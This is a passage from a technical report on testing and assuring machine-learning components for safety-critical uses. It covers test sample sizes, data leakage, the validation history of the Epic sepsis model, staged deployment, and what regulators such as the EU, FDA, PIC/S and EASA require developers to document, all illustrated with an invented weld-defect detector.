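overall sensitivity = Σ (share of group *g* among defects at the plant) × (sensitivity on group *g*).

Suppose a test set has 100 cracks and 100 other defects, and the detector finds 80 of the cracks and 98 of the others. Its raw sensitivity is 178 out of 200, or 89%. If only 5% of the plant's dangerous defects are cracks, sensitivity weighted by each type's share of those defects is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 98% = 97.1%. The detector therefore meets a 90% requirement, even though its raw score is below 90%. If the test set had too many easy defects instead, the raw score would be too high.

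Reweighting assumes that the test cracks resemble the plant's cracks, which is false if the developer chose the most difficult ones. It also hides the poor result on cracks again, so the safety case needs to report the 80% for cracks as well as the reweighted 97.1%.

### How many failure-free cases are enough?

Suppose a system fails on any one case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent. It then gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs a test that a system with failure rate *p* would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

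(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of cases, which the developer rounds up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Claim: failure rate below | Failure-free cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For low rates, the number of cases needed is about 3 divided by the rate. A sensitivity above 95% means a miss rate below 1 in 20, so finding 59 defects out of 59 is enough to show that the weld detector meets it. Films without defects do not count towards the 59.

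A test that allows no misses needs the fewest defects, but good detectors often fail it. A detector with a true sensitivity of 98% would find all 59 defects only 30% of the time. The developer can allow some misses if the test includes more defects. Each plan below gives 95% confidence that the sensitivity exceeds 95%.

| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance that a detector with 98% sensitivity passes |
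|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

The developer has to choose the test plan before testing. Suppose they plan for 59 defects, see one miss, and then extend the test to 93. A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would pass this combined procedure about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise its chance of passing.

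After the test, a lower confidence bound shows which sensitivities the result rules out. If the detector found 95 of 100 defects, the bound is the sensitivity *s* at which it would find 95 or more with a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(100, *i*) × *s*ⁱ × (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for *i* = 95 to 100.

The solution is about 89.8%, so the 95 defects model B found fell just short of meeting the 90% target. With 96 defects found, the bound would be 91.1%.

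These numbers are small for machine learning but large for a weld shop. At a defect rate of 1%, a plant makes about 20,800 welds for every 208 defects. Training needs the same scarce films, so each defect used for training leaves one fewer for the test. ONR wants developers to consider this scarcity when they first define a system, before they commit to borrowed or synthetic data. Developers could also make defective welds on purpose in a workshop, provided that radiographers and metallurgists can show that the defects look like those that occur by accident.

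### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The weld detector's target is modest because a final check follows it. Some systems, such as commercial aircraft, have no such backup. Aircraft must be so reliable that nobody expects a catastrophic failure during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

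By the formula above, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) and Butler and Finelli (1993) used such calculations to argue that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion using a weaker criterion. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. (If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the exact figure for *n* separate tests is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1).) Even this level of assurance would take about a billion hours, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

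Even demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires careful testing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must draw cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, reproduce its environment and judge every result correctly. They also need grounds to expect the future to resemble the past.

Conventional engineering gets round the limit by adding other evidence. Engineers examine the design and construction, and so become confident that the system has few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this confidence with test results. In a simple version, *q* is the probability that the system has no faults at all, and *x* is the probability that a faulty system would survive the test. After a failure-free test of *n* hours, the chance of surviving another 10*n* is

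(*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*¹¹) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*).

The method is conservative because it uses the value of *x* that makes this chance smallest. The result is 96% when *q* = 0.95 and 60% when *q* = 0.5. Most of the assurance therefore comes from *q*, since a system with a 95% chance of being fault-free already has at least a 95% chance of never failing.

Operating experience can then extend the claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a new system has so few copies in service that its first year might total only 100,000 operating hours. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that year, and each failure-free year supports the next, which has more operating hours. They call this bootstrapping. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, and notes that it exposes early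 users to more risk. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping where there is justified prior confidence. They agree that early users face more risk, but argue that this is ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start.

This reply does not help the weld detector much. A detector that misses 5% of defects certainly has faults, so *q* is zero and the formula reduces to *x*¹⁰, which can be as low as zero. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand AI components well enough, so they would trust the component less and rely more on simpler guards that check or limit what it does. Engineers can analyse a conventional guard and argue for a high *q*, but some guards need AI themselves, for instance to detect other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and propose several diverse layers, but the designer then has to show again that the layers do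 not fail together.

Testing the whole process directly against the plant's limit of 1 defective weld in 10,000 would take 29,956 welds. All of them would have to be free of dangerous defects after the final check, and someone would have to confirm this by a more reliable method. Testing the weld detector and the final check on known defects, including those the detector misses, and then multiplying the measured rates takes much less work.

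### Leakage and other failures of independence

The formula counts independent cases, and a test set usually contains fewer of these than it has films. Suppose it has 120 films that show 40 defects from three angles each. If the results for films of the same defect have a correlation ρ, and there are *m* films of each, the effective number of cases is roughly

number of films / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

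The 120 films are equivalent to about 60 independent films if ρ = 0.5 and to 40 if ρ = 1. The developer can avoid estimating ρ by counting each defect once and deciding beforehand how to combine its films.

Test cases must also be independent of the training data. Leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into training. Splitting the films at random can cause it, because one film of a weld may go into the training set and another into the test set. For example, suppose 40 of the 100 defects in a test set also appear in training from a different angle. If the detector finds all 40, and 51 of the other 60, its measured sensitivity is 91%, but its sensitivity on new defects is 85%. Splitting the films by weld prevents this error. Splitting them by site, welding crew or date is stricter, and tests whether the detector works on sites, crews or periods not represented in the training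 data.

A leak can also occur when an input contains the answer, such as an inspector's pen mark around a defect. The first version of a widely used sepsis model, discussed below, may have had a similar problem with antibiotics.

A test set also loses independence when it is used repeatedly, and using a fresh set for each attempt only partly solves the problem. A detector exactly on the borderline passes a 95%-confidence test 5% of the time. With five attempts on five fresh test sets, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once. To allow up to five attempts, a developer can require 99% confidence in each. Showing a sensitivity above 95% then takes 90 defects without a miss instead of 59, and up to 450 defects across all five attempts. An independent organisation that holds the films and reports only "pass" or "fail" can slow the leak of information, but it still needs to count the attempts.

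### Synthetic and simulated cases

Synthetic films can fill gaps in the coverage table cheaply, and the developer knows exactly where each defect is. But 2,995 synthetic films without a miss show a low failure rate only on films from the program that made them. If that program draws cracks too sharply, the detector may find all of them and still miss real ones. The problem is worse if the same program also made the training films, because the detector may have learned to recognise how that program draws defects.

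One way to check whether synthetic films can stand in for real ones is to make a synthetic copy of each of 100 real defective films, run the detector on both sets, and compare which defects it misses as well as how many. If the detector finds 95 defects in each set but misses different ones, the copies do not reproduce what makes a defect hard to detect. If it misses nearly the same ones, the developer has some reason to trust the synthetic films for similar defects, though not for types that were absent from the comparison.

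Physical simulation avoids some of these doubts. One proposal in ONR's trial would use video of falling sludge to judge how runny it is, which affects how far operators can fill a waste container. The companies expected to create the training data on a rig that drops materials with known properties. The rig would give reliable labels without exposing anyone to radioactive waste, but testing on it alone would not show how well the system works with real sludge and lighting and a dirty camera.

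Simulation is more convincing when the developer uses it to search for failures. A failure on a synthetic film gives the developer something to check on a real one, and does little harm if it turns out to be an artefact of the simulation. Success on synthetic films supports an estimate of the failure rate only after the developer has compared them with real films.

### Generalisation, robustness and neuron coverage

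Some researchers hope to supplement test scores with a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can be on new data than on the data it has seen. The bound assumes that both come from the same source. EASA asks applicants for such bounds in its guidance, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The contractors in EASA's project computed several and got precise ones for moderately sized networks, but the bounds were inconclusive for deep networks, the type usually used to read images. On some measures of complexity, networks that looked worse generalised better. A developer of a weld detector is therefore unlikely to get much from a bound at present, and it would not cover a new plant with different films.

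A robustness test changes an input in a way that should not alter the verdict, for example by adding noise or making a film slightly darker, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. EASA's contractors distinguish three groups of methods:

- Statistical methods apply many changes to many films and count the failures. They suit most of the properties that the contractors considered, but can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs.
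- Formal methods prove mathematically that no change within a given range alters the output. For most networks, they can do this only in the neighbourhood of one input at a time, and they become impractical as networks grow.
- Empirical methods, such as field trials and expert review of the outputs, are practical but give less confidence. The contractors would consider them for less critical uses.

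They recommend combining the methods. A proof that no brightness change of up to 5% alters the verdict on one film is a strong result, but only for that film, so the developer could pair it with a statistical test on thousands of others.

A robust program can still be inaccurate. A program that marks every film as free of defects gives the same result when a film is altered, but it misses every defect. Developers can estimate a failure rate in use from a robustness score only if they know how often each change occurs at the plant. The most useful result is a limit, such as the film density beyond which sensitivity drops below 90%, because the plant can reject films outside it.

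Software engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. If the tests never run a branch, they can't reveal a fault in it. Some developers have applied this idea to neural networks by counting the neurons that the test inputs activate. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this count is of little use because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100%. Developers can make 100% harder to reach by counting a neuron only if its output exceeds some level. But no neuron corresponds to a requirement in the way that a branch often does, so the figure still does not show which kinds of defect remain untested and is less informative than the coverage table of weld types and defects.

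### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, which took place between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

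The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Wong and colleagues describe this as substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

The disagreement was partly about what counted as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's IHPI, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. That definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Both sides may therefore have calculated correctly. A hospital that wants an early warning still needs to know, as the researchers asked,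 whether the score rises before doctors begin treatment.

A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed to the discrepancy. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model's predictions could have partly reflected their judgement. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier external validations.

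Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each site's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases.

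| Result for version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would find far fewer than 60% of its cases, even though every site had tuned the model to its own patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally.

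The exclusions in the last row of the table matter as much as the first row. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this excluded almost a third of the cases. If the model gave no usable warning for any of them, it found about 42% of all sepsis cases there, rather than 60%.

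Measured sensitivity also depends on the unit of testing. The 60% figure counts a patient as found if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. If each score is instead counted separately, based on whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity is 25% to 44%, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each true one. Tests involving runway signs require the same choice between counting single images and counting whole encounters.

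The 2026 study acknowledges weaknesses in its method. It identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so it could not count untreated cases. The model's own alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, making the model look more accurate. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

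### Shadow running and staged deployment

Shadow running, in which the new system receives real inputs but nobody acts on its outputs, would have exposed much of this variation before any patient depended on the model. Wong and colleagues did the reverse, keeping version 1 scoring patients silently once version 2 was raising the alerts. They would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

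For the weld detector, shadow running means that radiographers keep reading every film without seeing the detector's results. This tests the detector on the films the plant produces, whereas any test collection may differ from them. Suppose that among 10,000 welds, the radiographers find 94 dangerous defects and the detector finds 95, with 90 in common. Together they have found 99. Experts can settle the disagreements, but any defects that both missed remain unknown. If the two missed defects independently, the total would be about 94 × 95 / 90, or 99.2, so both would probably have missed at most one. They probably miss some of the same difficult cracks, in which case the total is higher. An ultrasonic examination of a random sample of welds, or a set of planted defects, would help to estimate how many both missed.

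After shadow running, the plant can hand over work in stages.

| Stage (invented example) | What the radiographer reads | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Every film, without seeing the verdict | 124 confirmed defects, no more than two missed |
| 2. Advice | Every film, after seeing the verdict | No sign that radiographers miss more defects than before |
| 3. Partial reliance | Flagged films and 20% of cleared ones | Miss rate in the sample consistent with stage 1 |
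| 4. Full use | Flagged films and a small sample of cleared ones | None, but the sampling continues |

At 1,000 welds a month and a defect rate of 1%, the first stage would last about a year. This is slow, but the radiographers are doing the same job as before, so the plant takes on no new risk in that time. The main objection to bootstrapping, that the first users bear the highest risk, therefore doesn't apply until stage 3, when 80% of the cleared films no longer get a second reading.

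ONR suggests that companies hoping to relax their early controls later consider from the outset whether their systems and facilities can be flexible enough to allow it. The plant should also be able to return to stage 2 if the detector misses a large crack. ONR recommends assessing what each change affects, and does not think every change requires complete revalidation. Retraining the detector can change the verdict on any film, so a cautious plant would put it back into shadow running and count from zero. A new label on the operator's screen, by contrast, might need only a brief check with the people who use it.

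## Documenting the choices and how assessors examine them

A plant can decide whether a change to its weld detector needs a new test only if someone wrote down what the old test was meant to show. Regulators in several industries have begun to specify what developers should write down. They ask for a lot of detail about performance metrics and test data, but much less about the optimisation metric.

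### What regulators want in writing

Of the main texts, only the EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 15 sets the accuracy requirement and requires developers of high-risk systems to state the level of accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include what the system is "designed to optimise for", why its performance metrics are appropriate, and how the developer tested it, with dated and signed test reports. Under Article 9, the developer must define metrics and thresholds before testing.

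These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

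The wording on optimisation gives developers wide discretion in what they report. The weld detector's developer could write that the system optimises "the detection of weld defects", which states the goal but omits the loss function, cross-entropy.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It recommends that developers report the loss function and other training settings, their reasons for the modelling approach, and a confidence interval for every performance estimate. It does not ask them to explain why the loss function suits the decision at stake. The guidance was still a draft in March 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), and even a final version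 would contain only recommendations.

The FDA's framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of a drug, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. FDA rates the consequences of an error as high. It rates the model's influence as low because of the sampling, so the overall risk is medium. This rating is reasonable for a fault that affects a whole batch, but too low for a fault in a single vial. If one vial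 in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including one. A plant could make the same mistake by rating its weld detector's influence as low because a radiographer reads a few of the films the detector cleared.

The strictest text on testing is *Annex 22*, a draft annex to the rules on medicines manufacturing from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. Under the draft, an expert in the manufacturing process should set the acceptance criteria before the acceptance test, and the criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the AI replaces. If the company splits the test data from a larger pool, the people who train the model should never have had access to the test data. The company should also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The draft doesn't cover the loss function or any other training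 objective.

The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of European medicines regulators in June, give early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22. The draft rules out generative and continuously learning models for critical uses, but this may change, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing the exclusion.

In aviation, EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA also publishes a concept paper with guidance for applicants. In Issue 02, from 2024, EASA asks them to describe how the loss function relates to the performance metrics, the most direct request of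 this kind in any of these texts. EASA took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026 and still called it "proposed" in a paper for a conference that September (EASA, 2026).

The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard on developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. Their 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives mid-2027 as the target for a separate report on how the standard applies to reinforcement learning, so developers who use that method will probably wait longest for guidance.

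In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the UK, the US and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, an advisory paper that sets out general principles.

| Text | Standing | Specific on | Vague or silent on | Optimisation metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Contents of the technical documentation, signed test reports | Pass marks, number of test cases | What the system is designed to optimise for |
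| FDA guidance | Draft, advisory even when final | Risk rating, confidence intervals, deviations from the plan | Pass marks, number of test cases | The loss function, but not why it suits the decision |
| PIC/S Annex 22 | Draft, publication planned for early 2027 | Acceptance criteria, access to test data, count of test runs | The confidence level required | Nothing |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, with Issue 03 proposed | The learning process | Pass marks | The loss function and its link to the performance metrics (Issue 02) |
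| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Aviation specifications for AI trustworthiness | How particular areas of aviation will apply them | Responds to the AI Act's requirements |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | In development | The process for developing and certifying products | Reinforcement learning, left to a later report | Not settled until publication |
| Joint nuclear paper | Advisory | General principles | Metrics, pass marks | Nothing specific |

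The AI Act, the FDA draft and Annex 22 do not explicitly require a developer to list the ways the optimisation metric could improve while safety gets worse. EASA's request for a link between loss and performance comes closer, but a developer could meet it by describing only cases where the two improve together.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method for building the safety case for a component that learns from data, and it sets out where in the argument developers need to justify each choice. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages, which run alongside development.

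Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable diagram with blanks for the details of the system. The diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, which has symbols for claims, the strategies for supporting them, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. The developer fills in the blanks and splits each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly.

| Stage | What the developer claims | Where the developer justifies the choices |
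|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in its environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements are a valid version of that share, and the model meets them | Reasons for the metrics and thresholds, with results from expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | A report on the data requirements and a log of how the team produced the data |
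| 4. Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are suitable | The model development log |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that played no part in development | Reasons for the choice of verification data and methods |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements on the real equipment, and staff can deal with broken assumptions | A log of deployment assumptions and the results of integration tests |

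Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector of road signs. In stage 3, the images come from a different camera from the vehicle's. The suggested justification is that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. An assessor could fairly ask for a test with the vehicle's camera, since two cameras with the same resolution can respond differently to glare. In stage 4, several candidates meet the requirements, so the developer weighs missed signs against false detections and records why one candidate has the best balance. In stage 6, the vehicle's computer requires a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, so the developer repeats the verification on that computer.

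The choice of loss function belongs in stage 4, the least developed part of the method. All three claims about the development approach rely on the model development log, which can show that the developer gave reasons but not that the reasons were good. The pattern also has no separate claim that the optimisation metric serves the safety requirement. A developer could add one and support it with results, for instance by showing that versions of the model with a lower loss also missed fewer cracks.

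The weakness in Stage 5 is that its raw test result is not the failure rate at the plant. Paterson and colleagues want testers to gather verification data with an adversarial mindset and to include more problematic cases than would occur in use, which produces an enriched test set.

Research teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment recommendations, emergency braking for pedestrians, and wildfire alerts. These examples show that people can use the method in different fields, but not that it stops unsafe systems from being accepted. Paterson and colleagues claim only some evidence of applicability, and they list defining precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

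### Meeting a requirement and having the right one

A test can show that the weld detector finds 90% of dangerous defects, but not that 90% is enough to keep the plant safe. AMLAS treats these as separate claims in stage 2. To show that 90% is enough, the developer needs expert review or a simulation of the whole system with a component that meets its requirements.

Such a simulation could show that the 90% requirement is incomplete. If the final check missed every defect that the detector missed, a detector that only just met its requirement would let through ten times as many defective welds as the plant can tolerate. The requirement therefore needs a second part that limits how many of the detector's missed defects the final check may also miss.

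Even a good simulation includes only the hazards that someone thought of. Paterson and colleagues describe applying AMLAS to software that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. During deployment, the team identified a hazard that was missing from its original analysis. The software could correctly classify a sample as positive, and so pass a test of classification alone, but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map.

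AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety analysis of the whole system has produced the right requirements for the component. An assessor therefore has to examine that analysis separately, even if the AMLAS argument is complete. Incident reports and trials of the whole process with planted defects are useful because they can reveal harm that the component's requirements do not cover.

### A completed record for the weld detector

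The record below brings the choices together. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A weld with a dangerous defect enters service and leaks. The limit is 1 weld in 10,000. |
| Requirement | The detector misses at most 10% of dangerous defects. This assumes that 1% of welds have one, and that the final check misses at most 10% of the defects that the detector missed. |
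| Metrics | Share of dangerous defects found, in total and by type and size. Share of sound welds flagged. |
| Threshold | At least 90% found, at 95% confidence over two permitted attempts, which means no more than 11 misses in 200. At most 5% of sound welds flagged. |
| Optimisation metric | Unweighted cross-entropy for training. From 20 versions, the developer chose the one with the fewest false alarms among those that found 98 of 100 validation defects and every large one. |
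| Known mismatches | Cross-entropy treats small and large defects alike. Cracks are too rare to affect the average loss much. The winning validation score is inflated. |
| Test plan | 200 dangerous defects from 200 different welds: 120 from the plant's archive and 80 made in a workshop. They include 40 cracks, and 60 of the 200 are large. Another 2,000 welds are sound. A separate team holds the films. |
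| First attempt | Failed, with 17 misses. The software had cut off the edges of films from one site. The developer corrected this and retrained. |
| Second attempt, on new films | Passed, with 9 misses. Found 33 of 40 cracks, 158 of 160 other defects, and all 60 large ones. Found 114 of 120 archive defects and 77 of 80 workshop ones. Flagged 84 sound welds (4.2%). |
| Final check | Inspectors examined 20 defects that the detector had missed, and overlooked 2. |
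| Residual doubt | The detector might find as few as 70% of cracks. The final check might overlook as many as 28% of the detector's misses. |
| Triggers for reassessment | Any retraining or new decision threshold. New weld types, film or X-ray equipment. A defect rate above 1%. Any missed large defect, or two missed cracks within three months. |

The plan allows only 11 misses because the detector has two attempts at the test. A detector with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would miss 12 or fewer of 200 defects about 3.2% of the time, which would be strict enough for a single test. With two attempts at that limit, it would have a 6% chance of passing at least once. Allowing only 11 misses cuts this to about 3%. A detector that misses 11 defects also finds 94.5% of them, just above the 94% that the plant's radiographers find now.

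The detector passed, but the evidence doesn't yet show with much confidence that the plant will meet its limit. If 5% of dangerous defects at the plant are cracks, the best estimate is that the detector misses about 2% of dangerous defects. After the final check, about 2 defective welds in 100,000 would then enter service. But the test results don't rule out that the detector misses 8% of dangerous defects, or that the final check misses 28% of those. If both were true, about 20 defective welds in 100,000 would enter service, twice the limit. Both rates are unlikely to be that bad at once, but the assessor has good reason to approve shadow running first and decide about full use later.

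When the evidence for a model is too weak, FDA says the developer can rely more on other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or give up or revise the intended use. For the weld detector, the easiest improvement is probably to test the final check on more than 20 missed defects.

### Six hard questions

An assessor who reads this record might ask the developer the following questions.

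1. **Why does a detector that may miss one defect in ten keep the plant within its limit?** Partly answered. The record gives the calculation and its assumptions, but it supports the assumption about the final check with only 20 defects.
2. **How many times did you run the test, and what happened when it failed?** Answered. The record describes both attempts, and the plan set a stricter pass mark to allow for them.
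3. **How could the number that training improved get better while the detector got worse?** Partly answered. The developer lists three mismatches, but can't list one that nobody has noticed, such as a marker that appears on most defective films.
4. **Which dangerous defects does it miss?** Answered for the types and sizes on record. Seven of the nine misses were cracks and none was large. The record doesn't explain why the detector misses those cracks.
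5. **Will next year's films resemble the test films?** Not answered. The archive shows what the plant produced in the past, and the workshop made 80 of the defects on purpose. Shadow running would provide better evidence.
6. **What result would have persuaded you not to use the detector?** Partly answered. Twelve misses would have failed it, but nothing in the record shows that anyone looked for other reasons to reject it.

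### Dates, failed runs and suppliers' secrets

PIC/S expects a company to approve a test plan in advance that sets out the metrics, the acceptance criteria, every step of the test and the method of calculation. The company must then justify any deviation, failure or unused test data. An assessor can compare the plan's approval date with the access log for the test data. If the company reports two test runs but the log shows that the data were accessed 14 times, the assessor can ask about the discrepancy.

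Developers have an incentive to leave out failed runs. If the weld record omitted the first attempt, the detector would appear to have passed on its first try, and a reader could not tell that the pass mark should have been stricter. Annex 22's count of test runs addresses this for the final test, but it doesn't cover the 20 versions that the developer compared on validation films, which the AMLAS development log can record.

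In a small organisation, the same people may have to label the test films and help train the detector. PIC/S allows someone who might have seen the test data to work on training only if they work with a colleague who has not. This makes deliberate misuse harder, but the first person may still unintentionally suggest a change that helps with the test films.

A supplier may refuse to hand over such records because they reveal how it built its product. PIC/S expects the manufacturer that uses the AI to have the documentation and review it, even if a supplier trained and tested the model. This is sensible because the manufacturer answers for the result. The supplier can still withhold some material. A plant can assess the weld detector without its code, weights or training films, but it needs the test plan, the number of runs, the results by defect type, the loss function, the rule for choosing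 between versions, and any known failures. If these are too sensitive to send, an assessor could read them at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement.

If the supplier still refuses, the plant can run its own test on films the supplier has never seen. This can show that the detector meets the 90% requirement, but not what the supplier optimised or which mismatches the supplier already knows about, so the plant would need a longer period of shadow running. Hospitals that adopted the first Epic sepsis model had good reason to want such a test.

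### What to repeat after a change

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. PIC/S asks for an evaluation of any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, including changes to the physical objects that the model examines. A company that decides not to retest must fully justify the decision. FDA bases the response to a change on the model's risk and on how much the change affects performance, and may expect the developer to repeat some steps of the original plan.

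Retraining affects more of the weld record than the sensitivity score. Suppose the old and new versions each find 95 of the same 100 defects but miss a different five. Sensitivity is unchanged, but the evidence about the final check no longer applies, because the inspectors examined only defects that the old version missed. The developer would have to retest the final check on the new version's misses. The list of known mismatches may also need revision if the loss function or the rule for choosing versions has changed.

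Some changes require new testing even if the model is not retrained. Changing the decision threshold alters the balance between missed defects and false alarms, and compressing the network may change its scores. If the detector is used on a new type of weld, the old test films may no longer be relevant, even though the detector itself is the same. For each change, the developer can go through the record row by row and note which entries still hold.

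Frequent updates would make this slow, so some regulators let companies agree on changes in advance. In drug manufacturing, FDA lets a company propose a plan for future changes, including which ones it may make without asking first. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the developer planned and the original assessment covered does not count as one. For the weld detector, such a plan might permit retraining on new films from the same plant if the new version passes a fresh test and another period of shadow running, but it should not let the developer lower the pass mark.

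### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this and explain away evidence that doesn't. She wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complains that hardly anyone has evaluated whether safety cases work.

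The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the best-known example of the problem. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved in its safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser supported the sign-off without properly checking the contractor's work. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the real risks. The accident shows that a safety case can fail in the way Leveson describes, but it does not show that a prescriptive checklist would have worked better.

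In their work on the Assurance 2.0 method, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger and propose explicit counter-arguments. Developers and reviewers write down "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. A reviewer can also build a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

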